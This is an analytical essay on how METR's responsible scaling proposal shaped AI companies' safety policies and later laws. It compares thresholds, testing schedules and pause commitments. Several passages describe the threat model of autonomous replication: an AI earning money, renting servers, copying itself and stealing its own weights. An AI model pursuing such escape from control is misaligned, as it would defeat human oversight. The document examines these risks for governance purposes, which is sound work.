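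All of these accounts come from Anthropic and METR. None includes a statement by OpenAI or Google DeepMind crediting ARC Evals, Anthropic or anyone else for its own policy. METR's claim about "many" developers presumably covers both companies, and METR has worked with both on pilot risk assessments, so it had opportunities to advise them. But a company can work with an evaluator without taking its policy from it, and Anthropic's thanks don't show where its competitors got their policies.

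The lack of such an acknowledgment is weak evidence either way. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have had nothing to acknowledge, since their own staff helped write the May 2023 paper on testing for extreme risks. Or they may have borrowed from Anthropic's policy and preferred not to thank a competitor. For these two companies, the wording of the policies is better evidence of influence than what the participants have said about where the policies came from.

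## How closely the first company policies match the ARC Evals proposal

Anthropic's first policy resembles the ARC Evals proposal in its general plan and in a few unusual details. The first policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow the same plan, but some of the wording that best indicates their sources appears in Anthropic's policy and not in the ARC Evals post.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also acknowledged ARC Evals, though more briefly than Anthropic had. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, recognised other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies and linked to the ARC Evals post. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, cited the same post in a footnote and thanked METR for its expertise. Both companies therefore knew of the proposal before they published their policies.

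### What a shared feature can show

A rare feature that appears in two policies suggests a connection between them, but a shared feature that most companies would have included anyway is little evidence of borrowing. Similarly, a teacher has good reason to suspect copying if two pupils make the same odd mistake in an exam, but no reason if they give the same correct answer, since both may have known it.

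The difference is clearer with invented numbers. If a company borrowing from ARC Evals had a 95% chance of including tests before release, and a company working alone had a 90% chance, finding such tests in a policy would favour borrowing by only 95 to 90, which is almost no evidence. If the chances for a threshold on autonomous replication were 80% and 10%, finding one would favour borrowing by eight to one.

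Nobody knows the real figures, and they change with time. In early 2022 a company working alone would probably not have thought of testing for autonomous replication. By December 2023 several companies had promised the White House that they would test for it, so OpenAI had a reason to include it even if nobody there had read the ARC Evals post.

A rare feature shared by two documents does not show who borrowed from whom, especially in the case of Anthropic and ARC Evals, which had been exchanging ideas. Differences are only weak evidence that a company worked independently, because it can adopt a competitor's idea under another name.

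### The five components compared

ARC Evals' five components are a convenient basis for comparison, but any sensible policy would resemble them, whether or not it derived from them. A company with a dangerous product would probably decide for itself what was too dangerous, how to test for it and what to do about a bad result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) later set out what the three companies' policies shared, but those similarities could also have several origins. Outside critics also treated the policies as a single kind of document. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the EA Forum, refers to the Preparedness Framework as "OpenAI's RSP", though that label doesn't show that the framework derived from ARC Evals' proposal.

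The components are more useful for showing how far each company was willing to bind itself. METR, then called ARC Evals, had asked developers to move from general principles to specific commitments, and its post linked to a guide with sample language for each component.

| Component | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Two triggers for ASL-3: a substantial rise in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of autonomous replication. ASL-4 left for later | Four grades of risk in each of four categories, with thresholds that OpenAI called "speculative" | Seven critical capability levels in four areas, described as "an initial set" |
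| Protections | Firm: lists of security measures required before training an ASL-3 model and of safeguards required before deploying it | Partly firm: a promise of stronger security at "high" risk, with examples of what this "might require" | Loose: five levels of security and four of deployment safeguards, not yet matched to the thresholds |
| Evaluation | Firm: Anthropic "will conduct" tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months | Firm in principle: tests as often as needed, including after any increase of more than twofold | An aim: "aiming to evaluate" after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning |
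| Response | Firm: "We commit to pause training" before capabilities outstrip security | Firm: no deployment if the risk is above "medium" after safeguards, and no further development if it is above "high" | Optional: the company "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add other protocols |
| Accountability | The board approves changes, and a designated officer reports to it every quarter | An internal group advises, the board can overrule executives, and independent auditors check results | Periodic review, with the role of outsiders still under study |

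Effective compute counts better training methods as well as computing power. If a new method achieves what would otherwise have taken twice the computing power, effective compute doubles. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the real danger. Since it would test after every fourfold increase, it expected to notice the warning in time.

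ARC Evals' example of biological weapons helps show how much the differences in firmness matter. If a new model could substantially help a novice make such a weapon, and its developer's security was too weak to prevent theft of the weights, ARC Evals wanted the developer to build no more such models until its security improved.

Anthropic promised more than that. It had to strengthen its security *before* training such a model, enough that hackers and terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal the weights and a state could do so only at significant expense. If a model unexpectedly passed the threshold during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

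If a test gave a warning and Anthropic decided that the test had been too cautious, the company could design new tests, update the policy with its board's approval and resume training. Some such provision was reasonable when the tests were so new, but it let Anthropic decide whether a warning from its own tests was valid.

Under OpenAI's framework, the outcome would depend on how much the novice knew. A model that enabled someone with an introductory university course in biology to create such a threat would count as "high" risk, and one that enabled anyone to create a known threat would count as "critical". OpenAI would not deploy the "high" model until safeguards had reduced the risk to "medium". It also promised to strengthen its security by the time a model reached "high", but did not promise to stop development if that work was late. It would stop development only if a model remained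 "critical" after safeguards. OpenAI could therefore have kept improving a model in circumstances where ARC Evals wanted developers to pause.

Google DeepMind's threshold for biological weapons, a model that could significantly help a non-expert to develop known biological threats, was close to ARC Evals' example. If its safeguards were not ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take another step, such as designing more precise tests, to make sure that no model reached the threshold without appropriate security. But it had not decided which of its five security levels was appropriate, so an outsider could not have told whether it was meeting its own standard.

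OpenAI came closest to the proposal on outside verification. It promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results and the related safeguards, although its own advisers and executives would decide how often. Anthropic mentioned external audits only in its early guesses about ASL-4. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance and recommended that outsiders start verifying results at ASL-3. OpenAI's promise at first meant less in practice than its wording suggested. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the EA Forum, pointed out that all the tests in the beta were illustrative and that OpenAI had not yet launched the scorecard for recording the results.

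### Autonomous replication as a marker

The strongest sign of ARC Evals' influence on all three policies is that they include the threat of autonomous replication. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), the group's main report on its tests, breaks this threat down into four abilities: making money, using it to obtain more computing power, installing and improving itself on new machines, and changing its approach when a strategy fails. The team did not require a model to be able to steal its own weights, so that the threshold would still be useful if someone else had already leaked or stolen them.

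The team tested four agents based on GPT-4 and Claude on 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the team did not think the tests could rule out the danger for the next generation of models.

Anthropic designed its own test in the same way. It listed five placeholder tasks, all simpler than full replication, which included exploiting a badly protected computer system, retraining an openly available model and adding a feature to existing software. Each was meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. The model could use up to about $1,000 of computing per attempt, which Anthropic estimated was the cost of eight hours of the expert's time.

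Anthropic's threshold, a "50% aggregate success rate", was less demanding than it sounds. A model reached it by passing half of the tasks, and it passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, because Anthropic expected that developers could easily turn an occasional success into a reliable one. With five tasks, a model had to pass three, so three successes in 50 attempts could have triggered the stricter safeguards.

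Anderson-Samways and colleagues noted that this threshold is difficult to translate into a level of risk to society. That makes the match with ARC Evals stronger evidence of influence, because a company that started from the harm it wanted to prevent could have arrived at many different tests. Anthropic chose short computer tasks as stand-ins for replication and supplied a working account where a task needed one, so that the model would not have to get past checks designed to keep out bots. ARC Evals had also used stand-ins and had supplied accounts for most of its tasks.

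Anthropic almost certainly borrowed directly from ARC Evals for this part of its policy. It wrote new tasks rather than copying ARC Evals' list, but its policy links to ARC Evals' August 2023 report on the tests, and it acknowledged the help of Christiano and ARC Evals in developing its own.

OpenAI covered the same threat under "model autonomy", which it said included "autonomous replication, adaptation, and AI R&D". The first two make up ARC Evals' term. OpenAI would rate a model "critical" if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction. Its sample tests included buying server space and finding freelance work, which correspond to ARC Evals' requirements for computing power and money. A model that could steal its own weights would also be "critical", though ARC Evals had deliberately left that ability out of its threshold.

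Google DeepMind came even closer to the original definition. Its "Autonomy level 1" described a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them "to run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". ARC Evals had warned that replicating systems might be impractical to shut down if even a small number of humans supported them, and Google DeepMind similarly thought that a model's activity might be especially difficult to constrain if well-equipped bad actors supported it.

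The companies did not agree on how urgent the threat was. Anthropic required stricter safeguards at the first signs of it and expected to place full replication at ASL-4. OpenAI reserved its top grade for full replication. A model that could rent a server and complete an odd job for money was only a "medium" risk, which OpenAI could release. (According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company later moved autonomous replication to a list of research areas that do not yet meet its criteria for tracking.)

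OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have learned of the threat from ARC's earlier tests and written their policies without any help from ARC Evals' September 2023 proposal. ARC had already tested GPT-4 for this ability at OpenAI's invitation, and Google DeepMind's researchers had discussed it in the May 2023 paper on extreme risks, where they credited ARC Evals' work.

### Anthropic: borrowing in both directions

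Anthropic's policy and the ARC Evals post both concentrate on biological weapons and autonomous replication. ARC Evals used them as its two worked examples. Anthropic named two sources of catastrophic risk, misuse and autonomous replication, and began its work on misuse with biological weapons. This shared focus was not inevitable, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind each covered four areas.

Half of it may have come from Anthropic. In early 2023 Barnes said that other people were thinking more about biological weapons than her team was, and Anthropic tested a model similar to Claude 2 for biological risks before it published its policy. But ARC Evals cited two 2023 papers on the subject, so it could have added the example without prompting from Anthropic.

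The two documents also both contain a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards or continue development because of what rivals do. A company would be unlikely to include such a clause by accident. ARC Evals suggested that a developer might continue if it thought the risk from others' scaling was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

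Anthropic's clause was much narrower. The company said it could imagine loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would present its case publicly as far as possible. Both clauses allow an exception because of other developers' conduct, and both require the company to involve the authorities and be open about the decision. OpenAI and Google DeepMind included nothing comparable in their first editions. The similarity therefore supports the participants' accounts that Anthropic and ARC Evals were in close contact, although the idea could have come from either of them.

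Several of the best-known parts of Anthropic's policy do not appear in the ARC Evals post, including the analogy with biosafety levels. Anthropic used ASL-1 for plainly harmless systems, such as a program that only plays chess, ASL-2 for the models it had at the time, and ASL-3 for the next level of danger.

Anthropic could not sensibly specify safeguards for abilities that no model yet had, so it used numbered levels and promised to define each one before training models at the level below, such as ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. It admitted that the analogy to biosafety levels was imperfect, because the highest biosafety levels cover germs that already exist, while the higher ASLs would cover systems that nobody had built.

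Amodei said that he devised this system, and its absence from the ARC Evals post is consistent with his account. The post also gives no testing schedule, so Anthropic probably devised the fourfold interval and sixfold buffer itself. The replication test came largely from ARC Evals, the levels came from Anthropic, and the general plan came from discussions that cannot be reconstructed from the two texts.

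### OpenAI: its own grades and some of Anthropic's vocabulary

OpenAI designed the core of its framework differently. Its categories were cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and a combined category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would grade a model in each category both without and with safeguards. The grade without safeguards would determine how much security the model needed, and the grade with safeguards would determine whether OpenAI could deploy it or develop it further.

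Neither ARC Evals nor Anthropic had proposed a threshold for persuasion. In an update for the British summit of November 2023, OpenAI already listed cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy as the risks it planned to track. ARC Evals had published its post only about five weeks earlier. OpenAI could have read it and started work in that time, but its staff had been discussing dangerous capabilities since 2022 and did not need a new source for such a list.

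OpenAI's policy most closely resembles Anthropic's in how it describes safeguards. Anthropic had distinguished the risks of "merely possessing" a powerful model, which called for containment measures, from the risks of "active use", which called for deployment measures. Three months later, OpenAI wrote that containment measures would reduce "risks related to possession of a frontier model" and that deployment mitigations would reduce "risks from active use". ARC Evals had drawn a similar distinction between theft and misuse, but without these terms.

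Both companies also put the scale of a catastrophe at "hundreds of billions of dollars" in damage or large numbers of deaths, a figure that the ARC Evals post doesn't include. Either similarity could be a coincidence, but together they make it likely that someone at OpenAI consulted Anthropic's policy while writing OpenAI's. Both companies also use the term "effective compute", but this adds little evidence because Kinniment and colleagues used it too.

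The wording of these phrases is evidence that Anthropic influenced OpenAI. ARC Evals had advised Anthropic, but the phrases are among the parts of Anthropic's policy that show the least sign of ARC Evals' influence, so they are weak evidence that it indirectly influenced OpenAI.

OpenAI's decision to bind itself was a larger change, but its origin is harder to trace. In February 2023 OpenAI called for public standards on when to stop a training run, but it set no threshold and did not promise to stop. By December it had set a threshold and made that promise. ARC Evals and Anthropic had published their documents in between, and OpenAI linked to one of them, so they may well have encouraged the change. The wording doesn't settle the question, because a rule for stopping is a general idea that OpenAI could have put in its own words even if it had borrowed it. The text does suggest that OpenAI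 designed most of the framework independently and borrowed some language from Anthropic, and autonomous replication can be traced to ARC Evals' earlier tests.

### Google DeepMind: several acknowledged sources

Google DeepMind had its own method for setting thresholds. For each area of risk, it identified the main ways a model could cause harm and defined the critical capability level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so. For biological weapons, for example, this produced separate thresholds for helping amateurs, who lack basic knowledge, and helping experts, who might use a model to develop something new.

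The method also led to two thresholds for AI research. One was for a model that could significantly accelerate work at a leading laboratory, for instance by tripling the pace of improvement in algorithms. ARC Evals had mentioned automated AI research only in passing, as an extreme case that might justify an indefinite pause. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) published the official announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, on 17 May. According to *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a version of that announcement on the EA Forum, the framework built on the company's own research into testing for critical capabilities.

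Google DeepMind appears to have borrowed its testing schedule from Anthropic. Both companies set one testing interval in effective compute and another of three months, and both wanted a "safety buffer" to cover the gap between tests. Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute, and Anthropic's buffer was also sixfold. There is no obvious technical reason to choose three months over two or four, so the match suggests copying. ARC Evals had asked companies to test promptly but had not proposed an interval, which makes Anthropic the more likely source.

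The shared phrase "early warning" is weaker evidence of ARC Evals' influence than it looks. ARC Evals wanted procedures for catching "early warning signs", and Google DeepMind called its tests "early warning evaluations". But Google DeepMind's framework links to the company's own post, "An early warning system for novel AI risks", so the phrase could have come from there.

The company named its other sources in a footnote, which lists the British government's guidance, the ARC Evals post and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, in that order. It also used the government's name for the approach, "Responsible Capability Scaling", and listed four core components: identifying dangerous levels of capability, detecting when a model reaches them, preparing safeguards in advance and involving outsiders "where appropriate". The first three correspond roughly to ARC Evals' limits, evaluation and protections.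 The fourth is much weaker than ARC Evals' idea of accountability, and the list contains no promise to pause.

Google DeepMind thanked METR for "contributing their expertise on Responsible Capability Scaling", which suggests that it received advice, whereas OpenAI credited a publication. This acknowledgment and the close match on autonomous replication make some direct influence likely, even though Google DeepMind did not adopt the firm pause that ARC Evals had considered essential. ARC Evals probably also influenced the company indirectly, through Anthropic's testing schedule and perhaps through the British government's guidance. The government published that guidance in October 2023, weeks after the ARC Evals post and after one of its ministers had begun to speak of responsible scaling.

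## How the policies spread to other companies and into law

In September 2023 Anthropic was the only company with a responsible scaling policy. By March 2025 METR counted twelve companies with something similar, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have since turned parts of the idea into legal duties. Many of the later companies published their policies just before a deadline they had agreed with governments, so government pressure best explains the timing. METR and Anthropic influenced the wording of some policies and had helped supply the idea that governments took up.

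### The British request of 2023

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the British Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. The UK Government asked about nine areas of safety and put "responsible capability scaling" first. Seven companies replied: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

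On 27 October the UK government published guidance to go with the replies, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause development or deployment if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. It said thresholds should be precise enough for observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had met them. It also advised companies to warn customers that they might have to reduce their access.

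This is close to ARC Evals' proposal of a month earlier. The main addition is that a company should tell the authorities when a model meets a threshold, and again before deploying it. Six of the nine areas in the British government's request covered things that many leading companies had already promised in the White House commitments of July 2023, but responsible capability scaling was not one of the six.

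The nonprofit contributed to the government's guidance, but it is impossible to measure how much. The government thanked the Alignment Research Center, which ARC Evals was still part of, for its contribution, and used ARC Evals' term "autonomous replication and adaptation". Donelan had also spoken of responsible scaling before ARC Evals published its proposal. But the government thanked about a dozen other organisations and academics, including the RAND Corporation and the Centre for the Governance of AI, without specifying what each had contributed. It had also shown the document to the companies before publication, and Anthropic's policy was already public.

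The guidance had no legal force, and the government described it as a potential menu for companies. Nate Soares thought most of the requests were fine, but wrote in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) that company policies did not address some key priorities at all. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI.)

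Anthropic had the easiest task because it already had a policy, then about two weeks old, when it sent the government its reply on 5 October. It later published that letter as *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023). The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research institute that scored the replies, found that no other company had yet published such a policy. However, the UK Government said in its press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, that "several" companies were already putting responsible capability scaling into action. The government may have meant unpublished work, such as the framework that OpenAI released in December.

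The request gave OpenAI a reason to write a policy that autumn, in addition to ARC Evals' proposal and Anthropic's example. It had less effect on other companies. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all replied to it, but when METR compared company policies in August 2024, it still had only those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare.

### The Seoul commitments and the Paris deadline

The British and South Korean governments obtained a firmer promise at their summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the commitments set out in the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

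The companies also agreed that the frameworks would describe when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, and explain how they would keep their models below that level. They promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not mitigate its risks sufficiently, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported. The companies had now promised to write a particular kind of policy by a particular date, whereas in 2023 the British government had asked companies to describe whatever policies they had.

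Each company would still choose its own thresholds. The UK Government reported that 27 countries at the same summit agreed to work on shared thresholds, including for AI systems that could help with biological and chemical weapons.

Google DeepMind announced its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May, four days before the commitments, so it was not yet bound by them. But Google was about to sign, and a company about to promise a framework has a good reason to publish its own first. The summit may therefore explain the date of this policy too.

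01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. In his 2025 talk, given as companies rushed to meet the deadline, Painter said that companies had been publishing policies over the previous two days and that he expected more the next morning. xAI published a draft, which METR (2025) still listed as a draft in March. Without the deadline, it is hard to explain why so many companies finished in the same week.

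METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve published policies at the end of 2025, and the nonprofit's home page still referred to twelve in October 2026. Besides the three leading companies, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI had published policies. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six signatories had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu.

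Ten of the original sixteen signatories of the Seoul commitments published a safety policy as promised, as did two of the four companies that joined later. METR's index lists no policies from companies that never signed, which fits the view that governments drove the spread. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because METR organises the index around the Seoul commitments and could have missed a policy from a non-signatory.

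### What the twelve policies have in common

METR has compared the policies in three editions of its "Common Elements" report. The August 2024 edition covered three policies, and the March 2025 edition covered twelve. The December 2025 edition added references to European and Californian rules. The following table gives METR's December count of nine elements.

| Element | Policies that include it | Policies that do not |
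|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards for deployment | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
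| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | None |

All twelve policies include deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a plan for updates, as almost any corporate safety policy would. Thresholds and conditions for halting distinguish a responsible scaling policy. Only six policies have thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta and Microsoft. These six are also the only ones with all nine elements.

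METR's claim that many developers have adopted policies built on its idea therefore depends on how much of the idea a policy must contain. Twelve companies have a document that METR counts, but only six of them have the combination that ARC Evals defined in 2023. Cohere's policy has neither thresholds nor conditions for halting. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are mostly outside the catastrophic risks that ARC Evals had in mind.

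METR is also generous in some of its entries. It counts xAI among the companies with capability thresholds, but xAI says that it "may utilize" them. Meta's written policy is much firmer. It says Meta would stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk.

The threats covered by the policies have changed as well, and the most common are now biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. In METR's comparison, only Magic lists autonomous replication by that name as a main threat, though Microsoft tracks "advanced autonomy", and Naver and xAI cover loss of control. Autonomous replication was the best textual sign of ARC Evals' influence on the first three policies, but it had nearly disappeared as a named threat by the time most companies wrote theirs.

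METR had changed its mind too. Painter said he had come to worry less about autonomous replication and more about AI systems that automate AI research, because it is very hard to say what a model cannot do if it can improve itself. A company that followed METR's advice in 2025 might therefore have left autonomous replication out of its policy. But including automated research is a much weaker sign of METR's influence. Google DeepMind had included it in May 2024, and Painter said companies rarely asked him why they should test for it, since many found the reason intuitive.

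### METR's direct advice

Painter said that METR "directly advises and helps many companies" with these policies. The clearest example outside the three leading companies is G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. G42 says it built its framework in collaboration with METR and SaferAI, another nonprofit that works on AI risk. G42 added in its press release that their insights had helped shape its approach to governance and risk mitigation.

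This is good evidence that METR influenced what the policy says. G42's policy is one of only three from outside the leading companies with all nine elements, as one would expect if METR had helped to write it. However, METR also chose the elements and did the counting, so a company that took its advice was likely to do well. G42 had also signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, so it had already promised governments a framework. METR's advice probably made the framework more complete, but there is little reason to think G42 would have published nothing without it.

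Magic, an American start-up that develops coding models, is a likely second case. It lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation (ARA)" among its threats, using ARC Evals' term and abbreviation. Magic could have taken the term from ARC Evals' published reports, so this is stronger evidence that it used the nonprofit's ideas than that the two worked together.

Small companies have the most to gain from outside help. Painter described companies at the frontier of AI research that have fewer than 30 employees. Companies that small are unlikely to have anyone whose job is to write safety policies. Someone had also told Painter that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean halting all research and putting the entire team on security.

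METR has written a template for developers that have not reached the frontier. It suggests that a company might define a catastrophic risk as one that could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. The template lists some hazardous capabilities, including cyberattacks and automated AI research, and leaves space for the company to add its own. METR calls its drafts illustrative and invites companies to contact it for help. This doesn't show how many companies used the template, but it would have made writing a policy easier.

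Painter said that larger companies' security experts, by contrast, already knew how to protect systems from foreign states and mainly needed to know what other companies were promising. METR's "Common Elements" reports provide that information, and may have spread the ideas of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at least as much as METR's own.

Another nonprofit, RAND, had a large effect on the security provisions. Painter called its report on securing model weights "very influential" on many of the policies. The report describes a series of security levels. The third is meant to keep out hackers who do not work for a state, and higher levels are meant to resist states. ARC Evals had asked companies to protect their weights well enough, and RAND's levels gave them a way to specify how much protection was enough.

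METR has also worked with Meta and Amazon on pilot assessments of risk, which is only weak evidence that it shaped their policies.

### Anthropic's example

Amodei has another explanation for why companies adopt safety practices. He calls it the "race to the top", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way it works. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done this, he wrote, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X.

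The mechanism can work even if the other companies don't care about safety. If leading researchers prefer an employer with a safety policy, a company without one will lose some of them and may decide it is better off writing one. Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He denies that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits there is a tension, because being in the lead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

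This explanation is plausible where companies compete for the same few people. It fits OpenAI, which published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and perhaps Google DeepMind, which took eight. In the recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, Amodei claimed that the three most prominent companies all had such a policy within "a few months" of Anthropic's, which is fair for OpenAI but slightly understates how long Google DeepMind took.

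Competition for researchers explains the policies of Meta and xAI less well. Both recruit many of the same researchers, yet they published their policies about 17 months after Anthropic, when the promise they had made in Seoul fell due. If recruitment had been the main pressure, they would probably have published sooner. It could still have made them more willing to sign the Seoul promise.

The essay also gives too little detail to check the claim. Amodei does not name a candidate or a rival company, or say that X was ever the responsible scaling policy. He may well have seen the effect many times, but he also has a strong reason to believe that the race to the top works, because he uses it to justify building powerful models at a company founded out of concern about them.

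Jack Clark made a similar claim about testing in the founders' conversation, saying that other companies had copied Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, "almost immediately". Critics replied online that Anthropic had not caused other laboratories' evaluation work. The former OpenAI employee who recalled all three companies starting such work in 2022 knew of no close copy of the team elsewhere. Another commenter pointed to the 2023 paper on extreme risks, led by researchers at Google DeepMind.

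The critics have the stronger case on testing, because the other companies appear to have begun that work at about the same time as Anthropic or earlier. Their objection is weaker against the claim about policies. Anthropic was the first company to publish thresholds with a promise to pause, and the first policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain details that probably came from Anthropic's.

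By 2025 companies had several examples to follow. Microsoft grades dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, the same four grades that OpenAI used in its first framework. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" resemble Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels". G42's threshold for biological weapons concerns a person with "only introductory biology experience", and OpenAI similarly refers to a person who has taken an introductory university course. Any one of these similarities could be a coincidence, but together they suggest that later companies read the existing policies and borrowed parts from several of them, not just Anthropic's.

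### Which explanation fits which company

The table below compares the three explanations for each of the twelve companies. Signs of METR's influence include direct advice and use of its published ideas.

| Company | METR or ARC Evals | Example of other companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Acknowledged advice | None, since it was first | Cited emerging government proposals |
| OpenAI | Cited the ARC Evals post | Some of Anthropic's wording | British request three months earlier |
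| Google DeepMind | Thanked METR | Anthropic's testing schedule | Published four days before the Seoul commitments |
| G42 | Acknowledged collaboration | Possibly OpenAI's biology threshold | Signed in Seoul |
| Magic | Used ARC Evals' term | Unclear | Joined after Seoul |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Pilot assessments with Amazon and Meta | Similar terms to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's in some places | Signed in Seoul |
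| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Signed in Seoul, met the deadline with a draft |
| Cohere, Naver | Unclear | Unclear | Signed in Seoul |
| Nvidia | Unclear | Unclear | Joined after Seoul |

Of the three explanations, only government pressure plausibly applies to every later company, and it best explains why companies as different as Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published a policy. It explains the contents of the policies less well, since Naver and Nvidia signed the same commitments as G42 but published policies without capability thresholds.

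The governments' influence was not separate from METR's, however. In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to what Painter called "a very similar set of ideas" to METR's. ARC had contributed to the guidance that the British government published seven months before it co-hosted the Seoul summit. ARC Evals may therefore have influenced companies it never advised, through the government that asked them for policies.

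The evidence for this route is indirect. The British government did not say which ideas it took from ARC, and by May 2024 the people drafting the Seoul text could also read the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and, at the very end, Google DeepMind. ARC Evals was probably one of several sources for the commitments, and the commitments were probably the main reason most of the later policies appeared when they did.

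### From promises to legal duties

Companies could break the Seoul commitments without any legal penalty. Since then, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act have given parts of the idea more force.

The Code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it is meeting its binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Under the Code, a company must also write a safety framework and give it to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. For each systemic risk it identifies, the company must define tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. According to the text that METR reproduces, the tiers must be measurable, and the company must define at least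 one that its model has not yet reached. Such a tier is very close to a capability threshold.

California's SB 53 went further on publication by requiring large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses whether a model has reached them. The law lets developers choose these thresholds, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

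New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that prohibition and brought the law much closer to California's.

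Some companies are now legally required to publish a framework, assess severe risks and report incidents, but they have no general legal duty to pause. The Code comes closest to imposing one, because its signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set their own criteria for that judgement, subject to the AI Office's supervision.

Suppose a company in California has a dangerous model whose weights it cannot protect, as in ARC Evals' biological weapons example. SB 53 does not itself require the company to pause, but it does require the company to comply with its own framework. Continuing would therefore break the law if the company had promised in its framework to pause, whereas a company that had promised only to consider further measures could consider them and continue.

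This gives a written pause commitment more force than it had in 2023, but it also gives companies a reason not to write one, since a vague framework is easier to comply with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment of twelve companies, found many of the commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether a company had kept them, and a court or regulator would have the same difficulty.

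In his November 2026 essay, Amodei outlined principles for further American legislation, including evaluators embedded in the companies and "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors. He still considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. His proposals are a sign that existing laws do little to slow a company down.

### METR's part in the laws

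There is less documentary evidence that METR shaped these laws than that it shaped the company policies. METR says it advises governments on assessing AI risks and provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, the body responsible for the Code. But METR does not claim on its website to have drafted any of the text, and it could have been helping the office apply rules that others had written.

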